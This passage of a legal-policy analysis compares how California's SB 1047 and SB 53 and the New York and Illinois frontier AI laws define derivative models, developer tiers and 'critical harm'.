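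The definition also lists other kinds of derivative, but none clearly includes the $500 version, which is neither an "unmodified copy" nor a copy with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning". The bill defined fine-tuning as requiring additional data. Oddly, someone who removed the safeguards by deleting a filter or editing the weights directly would therefore have made a derivative, while someone who removed them by fine-tuning would not.

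The remaining category, a copy "combined with other software", is the best candidate, since people rarely run a model without other software. But it would make almost every fine-tuned model in use a derivative, however much the fine-tuning cost, so the figures of 3×10^25 and $10 million would have almost no effect. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

A lawyer for the state could also argue that the $500 version is itself a covered model, because its weights still contain the original training, which took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. This argument is most attractive where the original developer did the fine-tuning, because rejecting it would let a company fine-tune its own model for $500, release only that version and bring back the copying loophole. But under this reading every fine-tuned version would be a covered model, which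 would make the separate rule for heavy fine-tuning unnecessary.

The developer's testing duty does more to limit the damage, because it doesn't depend on the word "derivative". The safety protocol had to describe "how the testing procedure assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". The bill defines these modifications to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, with no minimum cost, so a developer would have had to consider what a $500 fine-tune could do to its model. If tests showed that the model could help someone build a chemical weapon once its safeguards were removed, publishing the weights would probably still have breached the ban on release, because the original model would have "materially enabled" the harm.

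The developer would have escaped a narrower set of obligations. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards on derivatives and to make derivatives' actions traceable to them. Read literally, neither duty covered cheap fine-tuned versions.

All the evidence of intent supports the opposite reading. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the sponsors' guide to the bill, defines a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, without a cost condition. It also says that tests had to account for the possibility that someone could make the model more dangerous, and that a person who fine-tuned with less than $10 million of compute had no obligations. Together, these statements leave responsibility for cheap changes with the original developer.

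Outside readers understood the bill the same way. Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, wrote in August that the original developer was responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million. The law firm Pillsbury included the cost condition when describing new covered models but not when describing derivatives. Neither Zvi nor Pillsbury mentioned the mismatch with the enrolled wording.

It looks like a drafting slip, in which the drafters pasted in a phrase without reversing it to fit the sentence. Writing that the compute "does not exceed" 3×10^25 operations *or* its cost "does not exceed" $10 million would have filled both empty boxes in the table. The bill's wording already appears in the 22 August version in LegiPlex's comparison, so it stayed unchanged through the last week of the session. A court might have corrected the error by interpretation, since the bill required courts to construe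 it liberally to carry out its purposes, but Newsom vetoed the bill before any court had to interpret it.

### Distillation in the first RAISE Act text

New York's drafters addressed knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one, but they did not use a term for derivatives. The smaller model has its own weights, so it need not be a copy or a fine-tuned version of the large one. Its developer may not need the large model's weights either, because a collection of its answers may be enough.

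The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March, counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the larger model it was distilled from had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It set no minimum cost for the distillation itself. The version the legislature passed in June, S6953-B, covered a distilled model only if its own compute cost more than $5 million.

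A company might spend $300 million on a large model and then distil it into a small one for $3 million. Under the March text, the company would need a safety protocol for the small model and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The June text would not cover the small model. If the distillation cost $8 million, both texts would apply.

The distillation rule addressed the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that a distilled model can be cheap and still have many of the expensive model's capabilities. But the rule applied only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities", a performance test about as vague as the one California had dropped. It also covered only one generation, so a model distilled from another distilled model counted as a frontier model only if it met the main compute and cost tests on its own.

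The rule would also have done little about smaller companies, because the Act's duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A startup that distilled a rival's model for $8 million would have made a frontier model but owed no duties for it. In practice, the rule would mostly have covered smaller models from companies that were already large.

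Both New York texts of 2025 had one explicit rule for passing on responsibility. If a developer transferred all of its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the recipient became the large developer. An ordinary open-weight release would not have met this test, because the developer normally keeps ownership and grants a licence.

Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes the law the governor signed in December 2025 as still covering distilled models above the $5 million floor. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the later chapter amendment removed both the distillation rule and the $100 million cost condition. A distilled model now counts only if it passes 10^26 operations itself. The amended definition leaves unclear whether that total includes the computing used to generate the larger model's answers, which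 could matter for a company near the threshold.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model under the enacted laws

SB 53 has no category for derivatives either. New York and Illinois adopted its rule that later training, including fine-tuning, counts towards a model's compute total. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical".

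The rule is clear when one company does all the training, but less clear when a firm downloads another company's open-weight model and trains it further. Cooley advises firms that fine-tune, retrain or materially modify frontier models to assess whether the New York law applies to them, but does not say whether it does.

Who answers for a copy or fine-tuned version depends mostly on the definition of a "frontier developer". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill for the chapter amendment, defines this as a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. This most naturally means that the person's own computing must exceed 10^26 operations.

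In the earlier example, the original model took 2×10^26 operations and another firm fine-tuned it with 4×10^25. The total is 2.4×10^26, so the result is probably a frontier model. But the firm used only 4×10^25 operations itself, so it is probably not a frontier developer and does not have to publish a transparency report. To be a frontier developer under the enacted laws, it would need to add more than 10^26 operations of its own. The final text of SB 1047 would have made the same firm a developer, with a full set of safety duties.

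The compute definition includes "the original training run" without specifying who carried it out, so a regulator could try to read it more broadly and count the original developer's operations as the firm's. Under that reading, anyone who fine-tuned such a model on a single rented chip would be a frontier developer. The words "has used" weigh strongly against this reading, and a legislature that wanted to regulate hobbyists would presumably have said so more plainly.

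Under the narrow reading, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and an unrelated firm adds 2×10^25. If the totals combine, the finished model exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations, but neither company has used that many. Neither would then have to report publicly on the model.

The original developer's position is also uncertain. SB 53 requires a transparency report for "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. *More on SB 53*, a critical post in the Out of Control newsletter, asked who had to report when someone unaffiliated with the developer made the modification. The developer might not know about it, and whoever modified an open-weight model might be anonymous. The post concluded that SB 53 appeared to hold the original developer responsible and proposed adding a sentence to rule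 this out.

The post's reading is possible but probably too pessimistic. In New York's version of the rule, a frontier developer must publish the report when the developer itself deploys the modified model, and deploying means making a model available to a third party. If a stranger alters the weights and posts them online, the stranger is the one who deploys the modified model. Even so, adding the proposed sentence would have had no downside for legislators and would have removed some doubt for open-weight developers.

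Incident reports raise the same problem, because a frontier developer must report incidents involving "its" frontier models. Under Hochul's approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an original developer reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of its knowledge. This suggests she expected original developers to report at least some incidents involving other people's versions. The reporting section of the chapter amendment doesn't include that allowance, although another section preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

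## Large developer: which companies count

The enacted state laws sort developers into two tiers. A *frontier developer* has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Both tiers must publish basic facts about new models and report serious incidents. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

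SB 1047 had no such tiers, so anyone who trained a covered model owed all of a developer's duties.

### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that safety laws should cover the large companies at the frontier rather than particular models or uses. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the paper on 7 July 2025, after Dean Ball had joined the White House's science and technology office.

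They argue, in part, that training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing power to work through a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Training compute is also getting harder to count. A developer might or might not include the computing used to generate artificial training data or to complete a failed run before restarting it. If two states had different rules for counting these, the same model could be covered in one state but not the other.

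They also pointed to dangers that rules about large models would miss, because these dangers do not come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model.

A law aimed at companies can also avoid defining a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and recombine old ones. It can instead require a company to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it has found. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, so separate requirements for each may be redundant. It suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead.

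Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI companies to banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. The comparison works well for a model that a company runs on its own servers and keeps updating, but less well for an open-weight model, which is more like the pill because its developer no longer controls the copies.

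### Evasion, small companies and the choice of revenue

One objection is that a company could split itself up so that no part exceeds the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. The state laws use one of these methods, adding the developer's revenue to that of its "affiliates", meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. A technology giant's revenue therefore counts towards the total for a laboratory it controls, but probably not for one in which it holds only a minority stake.

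The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded they did not have a very good answer to this, though they thought the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

Their sample definition covered anyone who had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one, but the states did not adopt this measure of size. The sample definition would cover a laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent $2 billion a year on this research and sold nothing. Under the state laws, that laboratory would stay in the lower tier until at least the year after it started earning substantial revenue, even if it were training the most capable model in the world.

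Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, saw this as an advantage. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so stood to gain from exempting them. They argued that startups raise large sums because training is expensive, so high spending does not show that a company can afford lawyers and auditors. They added that revenue comes later, once a product has succeeded.

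Which measure is better depends on what the threshold is for. Revenue is a reasonable measure of which companies can afford to comply, but a poor indicator of which ones are building something dangerous. Research spending is a better indicator of danger, and a company that can spend $1 billion a year on research can presumably afford to comply as well.

Some still defend training compute as a threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that outside parties can verify it after training. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends it as a first filter for choosing which models to test, with any restrictions based on the test results.

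The states adopted a hybrid, in which a developer's revenue matters only if it first meets the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called hybrids a possible intermediate step that would keep some of the drawbacks of regulating models. One drawback is already visible, since a company with $50 billion in revenue is not a frontier developer if it has no model above 10^26 operations. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models shows how much a leading developer can do below that threshold.

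### SB 53's three tests

As of 8 July 2025, SB 53 defined a "large developer" by compute alone, as a person who had trained, or begun training, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Eight days later, Wiener agreed to add a second condition, annual gross revenue of more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said this would spare smaller startups, and cited doubts from Newsom's expert group about relying on compute alone. The same amendments deleted a legislative finding that the compute threshold "captures only highly resourced developers".

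The committee noted that Anthropic had recently used the $100 million figure in a proposal for a transparency law, published on 7 July. Official records rarely link a number in a bill to a company this directly. But the proposal was public, so the note does not prove that Anthropic lobbied the committee for the figure.

The September amendments raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, counted affiliates' revenue toward it and created the lower tier. The committee's September analysis listed the higher figure and the lighter duties among its concessions to opponents. But the new structure was stricter than the July one for some companies. The table shows three companies that have each trained one model above the compute threshold.

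| Annual revenue | 8 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Full duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $200 million | Full duties | Full duties | Basic duties |
| $600 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The July revenue test would have exempted the smallest companies completely. Under the enacted law, they have to publish a short report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and protect certain whistleblowers. The enacted law eased the rules for companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which no longer had to publish a safety plan.

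### Who may change the definition

The July text would have let California's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The committee's staff expected that the Attorney General could change the numbers in the definition and also replace compute with a test of capabilities or financial resources. If the Attorney General adopted no regulation, the original definition would stay in force.

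The power had a limit that favoured small companies. If the Attorney General found that poorly funded developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required the office to send the legislature a report proposing how to manage that risk. Only the legislature could bring those developers under the law.

In September the drafters replaced this power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature, which is a much weaker way to keep the definition current. If the $500 million test missed an important laboratory, the July text would have let the Attorney General correct it after consulting the industry and others. Under the enacted law, both houses have to pass a bill and the governor has to sign it. Opponents of the power had a reasonable argument, since a company planning a training run two years ahead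 could not have known which definition would apply when the run finished.

New York gave its regulator more authority, but apparently over what covered companies disclose rather than which companies are covered. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law and require additional reports or publications. The office is to recommend changes to the law itself in an annual report starting in 2028.

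### New York's change from training costs to revenue

The RAISE Act first classified companies by how much they had spent on training. An early Senate print defined a "large developer" as a person who had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 kept the $100 million total and moved the $5 million minimum into the definition of a distilled model.

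After that change, the test of a company's total spending mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled from other developers' models. Any other model had to cost more than $100 million to count as a frontier model, so a company that had trained one had already spent enough to be a large developer.

The bill counted a company's total spending toward the $100 million threshold, with no time limit, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the figure as annual spending. A company that crossed the threshold could therefore never fall back below it. The revenue test uses only the preceding year's revenue, so a company can move between tiers as its sales rise and fall.

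New York governors can bargain with the legislature over a bill it has already passed because they might otherwise veto it. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, she objected in her memorandum that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text she signed did not yet contain the changes she had negotiated. Three days later, DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) had to rely on press reports that revenue would replace training costs and that the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models would be removed.

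MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced the amending bill in January, the day before the 2026 session opened, and that it replaced much of the Act with California's wording but kept several of New York's own provisions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article that the Act had created and replaced it with a new one. The $500 million test therefore came in with the California wording, and nobody needed to ask for it separately.

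This makes lobbying hard to trace. In May 2025, shortly before New York's legislature passed a $100 million training-cost threshold, Appenzeller and Perault publicly attacked such thresholds and asked for revenue thresholds instead. Their post is good evidence of what some investors wanted, but it did not mention the RAISE Act. They also favoured far higher figures, citing a Texas proposal of $100 billion, 200 times the figure New York adopted. DLA Piper, Morrison Foerster and the Future of Privacy Forum describe the governor's deal, but none names a company that asked for the revenue test.

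New York's removal of its compute-cost condition caused confusion. In July 2026, four months after Hochul signed the amendment, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still described New York's law as requiring more than $100 million in compute costs.

### One laboratory under each version

Suppose an independent laboratory has trained one general-purpose model with 1.2×10^26 operations. It has spent $300 million on training and had $200 million in revenue last year.

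The $300 million is irrelevant under California's texts. Under the RAISE Act as signed, only part of it counts, because the Act defined "compute cost" as the cost of computing for a model's *final* training run at average market prices, which excludes experiments and failed runs. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used in earlier examples, the final run cost about $167 million, so the laboratory is a large developer. At $1 per chip-hour, the run cost about $83 million, so the laboratory has no duties under the Act, even if it spent $300 million overall because it ran more experiments.

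Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run. They feared that counting research costs would make a $100 million test cover startups, but New York's definition had already excluded those costs.

The table assumes the $2 price.

| Text | Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Large developer | Publish a safety protocol; publish risk assessments for new models and for internal use; report incidents within 15 days; give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns |
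| SB 53, 17 July 2025 | Large developer | The same, plus publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, report imminent threats to life within 24 hours and pay for annual audits from 2030 |
| SB 53, enacted | Frontier developer | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Large developer | Publish a safety protocol and review it yearly; keep detailed test records; put appropriate safeguards in place; not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk; report incidents within 72 hours |
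| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Frontier developer | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |

All five texts also prohibit certain false or misleading statements about safety.

The basic facts are the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A laboratory could publish all of this without testing its model for dangerous capabilities. The earlier texts required the same laboratory to explain how it tested for catastrophic risks and what it did about them.

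If the laboratory's revenue rises to $510 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2028. It must then publish a risk framework, include summaries of its risk assessments in its reports on new models, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. In New York, it must also file a disclosure statement identifying its owners and pay a share of the new regulatory office's costs. That share is larger when fewer companies meet the definition.

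### Illinois adds auditors to the upper tier

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Senate-passed text of SB 315, uses the same $500 million test. It also follows New York in requiring disclosure statements and fees from large frontier developers. It sets a penalty for operating a "large frontier model" without a statement but never defines that term. The same phrase appears in Morrison Foerster's summary of the New York provision, which suggests that the Illinois drafters copied it from New York.

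The new requirement is an annual independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For the laboratory whose revenue passed $500 million in 2027, the duty begins at the end of March 2028. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The company must give the auditor unredacted documents but can require the auditor to read them on company premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

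The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the section of the law on frameworks and transparency, which includes following its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily, although the public could read the framework and judge it.

California's short-lived audit requirement rested partly on the mistaken belief that New York's RAISE Act also required audits. In July 2025, the committee's staff called audits arguably the most significant difference between SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and treated New York's supposed requirement as a sign of their importance. The version New York's legislature had passed in June did not require audits.

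The Illinois audit requirement emerged late in the session, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Advocates had failed to get audits into either of the earlier laws. MultiState also says that a key participant in the debate suddenly changed position and backed the bill, and it appears to mean OpenAI. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, less than two months after the first Senate amendment.

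Illinois requires a smaller frontier developer, such as one with $200 million in revenue, to report critical safety incidents. But the law's main penalty clause sets fines only for "a large frontier developer" that fails to do so.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supports matching state laws. MultiState reports that the company sees them as the foundation for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". If enough states adopt the same rules, companies get something close to a national law without waiting for Congress. A developer then has to work out which tier it is in only once, which gives it a reason to want identical definitions even where it would have preferred different ones.

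The states' tiers for developers are more alike than the duties attached to them. California gives a large frontier developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours. Only Illinois requires it to hire an auditor.

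## Critical harm: the damage SB 1047 set out to prevent

"Critical harm" was SB 1047's term for the disasters that developers had to guard against. The ban on release, the safety protocol, the incident reports and the yearly compliance statement all depended on its definition. Developers had none of these duties for harms outside that definition, however severe.

### Hazardous capability

The first drafts relied mainly on a different term, "hazardous capability". In the March 2024 text, as the Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, a model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable any of four harms:

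- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did $500 million or more of damage
- acts by a model on its own that would be crimes for a human and that cost $500 million or more
- other threats to public safety that were comparably severe

To count as critical, a harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

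The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, supported the bill but asked Wiener to drop the $500 million figure. It called the figure "remarkably high" and thought developers would struggle to apply it in early testing. The concern about testing seems right. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a copy of a water company's control system, but the cost of a real attack depends on which company it hits and how fast the staff respond. But without the figure, the ability to help attack one small water company would have counted as a hazardous capability, and supporters could no longer have described the bill as limited to catastrophes.

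The institute also noticed that weapons counted only if they caused mass casualties, while cyberattacks and autonomous crimes counted only if they caused enough monetary damage. The weapons category therefore excluded a radioactive bomb that contaminated a port without hurting anyone, whatever the clean-up cost, and the cyberattack category excluded an attack that killed hundreds of hospital patients but damaged little property. The fourth category might have included both.

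The institute wanted property damage to count as critical harm in the weapons category. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection fixed the other half of the problem by adding mass casualties to the cyberattack and crime categories. It kept the $500 million figure, which would rise with inflation from 2026, but never specified a number for "mass casualties".

No model had caused any of these harms, and some opponents thought none would. Chamber of Progress told the senators that the bill forced developers to deal with "imagined threats". The Senate staff replied that leaders of the AI industry had publicly warned of the same dangers. The Assembly staff were more cautious about existing models, writing that it was "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

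### One term instead of two

By early June the bill used both "hazardous capability" and "critical harm", and it defined "critical harm" by referring to the list in the definition of "hazardous capability". The privacy committee merged the two terms and presented the change as a simplification, but it also altered what developers had to consider.

The old definition included capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified a model to demonstrate them. Trade associations had complained in May that this made developers answer for models whose safeguards other people had bypassed. The committee deleted the passage. If university researchers fine-tuned a model until it could design a dangerous virus, their demonstration alone could show under the old text that the original model had a hazardous capability, but under the June text it was only evidence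 of risk. Developers still had to protect against unsafe modifications.

The merger also changed the ban on release. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual" could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Staff worried that "refrain" required developers only to try, so they prohibited release outright. They also removed the reference to an individual, so the ban now clearly applied to a model that might do the damage on its own.

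The June ban applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The enrolled text, reproduced by AGORA, changed "can" to "will". A developer whose tests show that its model can design a nerve agent might give access only to a few vetted laboratories. The model can enable a critical harm, but the risk that it will may be small. The final wording gave such a developer a better argument that its restrictions on access made the release lawful.

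### Harm that could have happened anyway

The drafters tried three wordings to exclude harms that someone could have caused without an AI model, such as a poisoning by someone who could have learned the method from a library book.

The first was the March test, under which harm counted only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The committee's staff objected that the bill might not cover a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the person who made the robot's model could just as easily have picked up a knife. Mass casualties would probably require a fleet of robots, but the flaw was real, because the comparison makes much less sense when a model does the killing itself than when it helps a person.

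Wiener and the sponsors told the staff they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The June text therefore excluded harm from information a model produced if that information was "otherwise publicly accessible". Physical harm by robots, such as a stabbing, was no longer excluded because the new exclusion applied only to information.

The staff admitted that the new wording was imperfect. It gave AI developers some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields them from liability for what their users post. The source of public information also made no difference, so if one advanced model put a nerve agent recipe online, other models could repeat it without causing a critical harm under the bill's definition.

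The June wording also left unclear whether a method counted as public if its steps were scattered across many sources. If the steps for making a virus more contagious were spread over forty obscure papers, all free to read, hardly anyone but a specialist could put them together. A developer could argue that its model had only repeated public information, and the state could reply that nobody had published the assembled method.

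The August amendments mostly settled this by requiring the information to be "reasonably" accessible to "an ordinary person". Calvin explained that it would be a critical harm if a model did the expert work of combining obscure virology papers and someone used the result to make and release a bioweapon. The enrolled text also required the information to be available from a source other than a covered model or its derivative, so a recipe available only from a covered model would not qualify.

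The table applies the three wordings to attacks that cause mass casualties.

| Attack | March 2024 | June 2024 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fleet of robots stabs people | Doubtful | In | In |
| A model repeats a weapon recipe from a popular website | Out | Out | Out |
| A model assembles a weapon method from obscure papers | In | Arguable | In |
| A model repeats a recipe that is online only because another covered model wrote it | Probably out | Out | In, if the model's help was material |

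A commenter on Zvi's guide to the bill thought the ordinary-person test excluded too little, because ordinary people cannot write computer viruses and a lot of software is insecure. The commenter feared the bill would in effect outlaw any competent coding model that users could jailbreak, even one that did more good than harm.

This argument has some merit, since most useful technical help is beyond an ordinary person's ability. But a harm that didn't qualify for the exclusion was not automatically critical. The coding model would still have had to contribute to a disaster on the scale the bill described, and the ban applied only if the risk of that was unreasonable.

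The wording was ambiguous. "Accessible" might mean that a person can open a document or that they can understand it. Anyone can open a free virology paper, but not everyone can understand it. Calvin's explanation depends on the second meaning, but a court might have chosen the first.

### From "enabled" to "materially enabled"

The June definition included harms "caused or enabled" by a covered model. Read literally, "enabled" could include trivial help, such as translating an email to a terrorist's chemical supplier. The August amendments changed the phrase to "caused or materially enabled". The bill did not define "materially", so judges and juries would have decided how much help was enough.

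As Calvin pointed out, the phrase followed ordinary tort law, the law on compensation for injuries. It restored, in a more sensible form, part of the comparison that the committee had removed in June. Whether the attacker could have managed without the model now mattered only for harms that the model enabled, not for harms that it caused itself, so the robots' developer could no longer use the knife as an excuse.

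The drafters did not change every passage, and the enrolled text still required a developer's tests to evaluate the risk of "causing or enabling a critical harm". Leaving out "materially" here probably made little difference, because the definition of critical harm already contained the word.

The enrolled text had two other exclusions. One excluded harm caused by a covered model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the software's ability to cause the harm. For example, if a criminal gang's attack program used a covered model only to write its ransom notes, the damage would not be a critical harm.

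The other exclusion covered harms that did not result from the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model. On its own, this would have protected developers very little, because creating a model contributes to everything that people later do with it. Most of the protection came from the word "materially". Including storage, however, kept developers responsible if thieves took a model's weights from a badly secured computer and used them in an attack.

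### Cyberattacks and autonomous crime

The drafters also rewrote two of the four kinds of harm.

| Harm | March 2024 | June 2024 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million, in one incident or several related ones | Mass casualties or $500 million, if the model conducts the attack or gives "precise instructions" for it |
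| Autonomous crime | $500 million of damage from conduct that would be criminal for a human | Mass casualties or $500 million, from conduct that would be a "serious or violent felony" | Mass casualties or $500 million, from conduct with limited human oversight that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |

The cyberattack category was narrowed so that general lessons about how power stations work would no longer count, even if an attacker found them useful. A harder case is a model that finds an unknown flaw in a power company's software but leaves the attacker to work out how to exploit it. The model may have done the most difficult part without giving precise instructions for an attack. State lawyers could have argued that this fell under the fourth category, which covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The developer would have answered that the legislature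 had already decided which cyberattacks to include.

The crime category became narrower and then wider. California law lists its serious and violent felonies, which include murder, robbery and arson but not ordinary fraud. The June definition would probably not have covered a model that defrauded people of $600 million on its own, but the enrolled one would. The drafters also replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which is easier to satisfy. A model whose operator checks on it once a day probably meets the new wording, though it may not be fully autonomous.

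This explains a complaint that the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made in a *Floor Alert* sent to legislators on 23 August 2024. They objected that the bill "still" defined critical harms broadly enough to include automated phishing campaigns, which use fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. They were right that phishing could qualify, and the June wording would probably have excluded it. But they didn't mention that a campaign would have to cause $500 million in damage, which would take 500,000 victims if each lost $1,000. It is hard to see why a fraud of that size should not count.

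### What the trade associations and Anthropic wanted

The coalition behind the alert told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification can fix" the bill, and it did not propose a better definition for Wiener to adopt. Its main argument about causation was a comparison with engines. The California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to imagine a law that required engine designers to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around their engine, and held them automatically liable if somebody did.

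In its July letter, Anthropic used a similar comparison but reached a different conclusion. The company wrote that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent such misuse. It argued that AI developers, by contrast, can in principle train their systems to avoid destructive behaviour, and so have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

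The disagreement is about whether the maker can do anything about misuse. The engine comparison works fairly well for an open-weight model after a stranger has removed its safeguards, but badly for a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can refuse requests and ban users. The Chamber also exaggerated what the bill required. According to the transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener had told the June hearing that developers had to mitigate the risks, "not to eliminate them".

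Anthropic asked for the definition to exclude military and intelligence operations that served US national security objectives, so that a company would not be liable when the government lawfully used force. It also asked for the deletion of the fourth category of harm, which it called a "vague catch-all", but did not ask for a higher damage figure.

The enrolled text included neither requested change. The two were connected, because the catch-all was probably the most likely way for military use to count as a critical harm. Lawful force is not a crime, so the autonomous crime category would not usually apply. A foreign power grid would not usually count as critical infrastructure, because the bill defined the term as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect "in the state".

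Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that "materially contributed" to the catastrophe. The word "materially" entered the bill's definition of critical harm a few weeks later, but there it described the contribution of the model, not of a flaw in the safety plan.

Suppose a company follows an excellent safety plan, but its model still helps someone build a weapon by a method no expert had foreseen. Under Anthropic's test, the company would not share liability. Under the enrolled text, a critical harm would have occurred, but the company could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, and the quality of its safety protocol would count in its favour.

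In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company praised the bill for tying liability to the quality of a developer's safety protocol. Its remaining concerns were mostly about audits and court orders issued before any harm had happened. The letter did not mention the catch-all or the military exclusion, but Anthropic may still have had concerns about them, because it listed its smaller unresolved points only as examples.

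### New York's first definition

New York's legislators took over the term "critical harm" and replaced "mass casualties" with a number. Under the New York State Senate's final print of the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, a critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. (A table by Davis Wright Tremaine comparing the Act with SB 53, which uses the term "catastrophic risk", mentions only deaths.)

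The harm had to occur because either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The Act had no separate category for cyberattacks, no catch-all and no exclusion for public information.

| Event | SB 1047, enrolled | RAISE Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
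| A radioactive bomb contaminates a port, injures nobody and costs $2 billion | In only through the catch-all | In, if the developer is sufficiently responsible |
| Criminals direct a model at every step of an attack on California's power grid, which costs $5 billion | In | Out |
| A model acting alone steals $700 million | In | Out |

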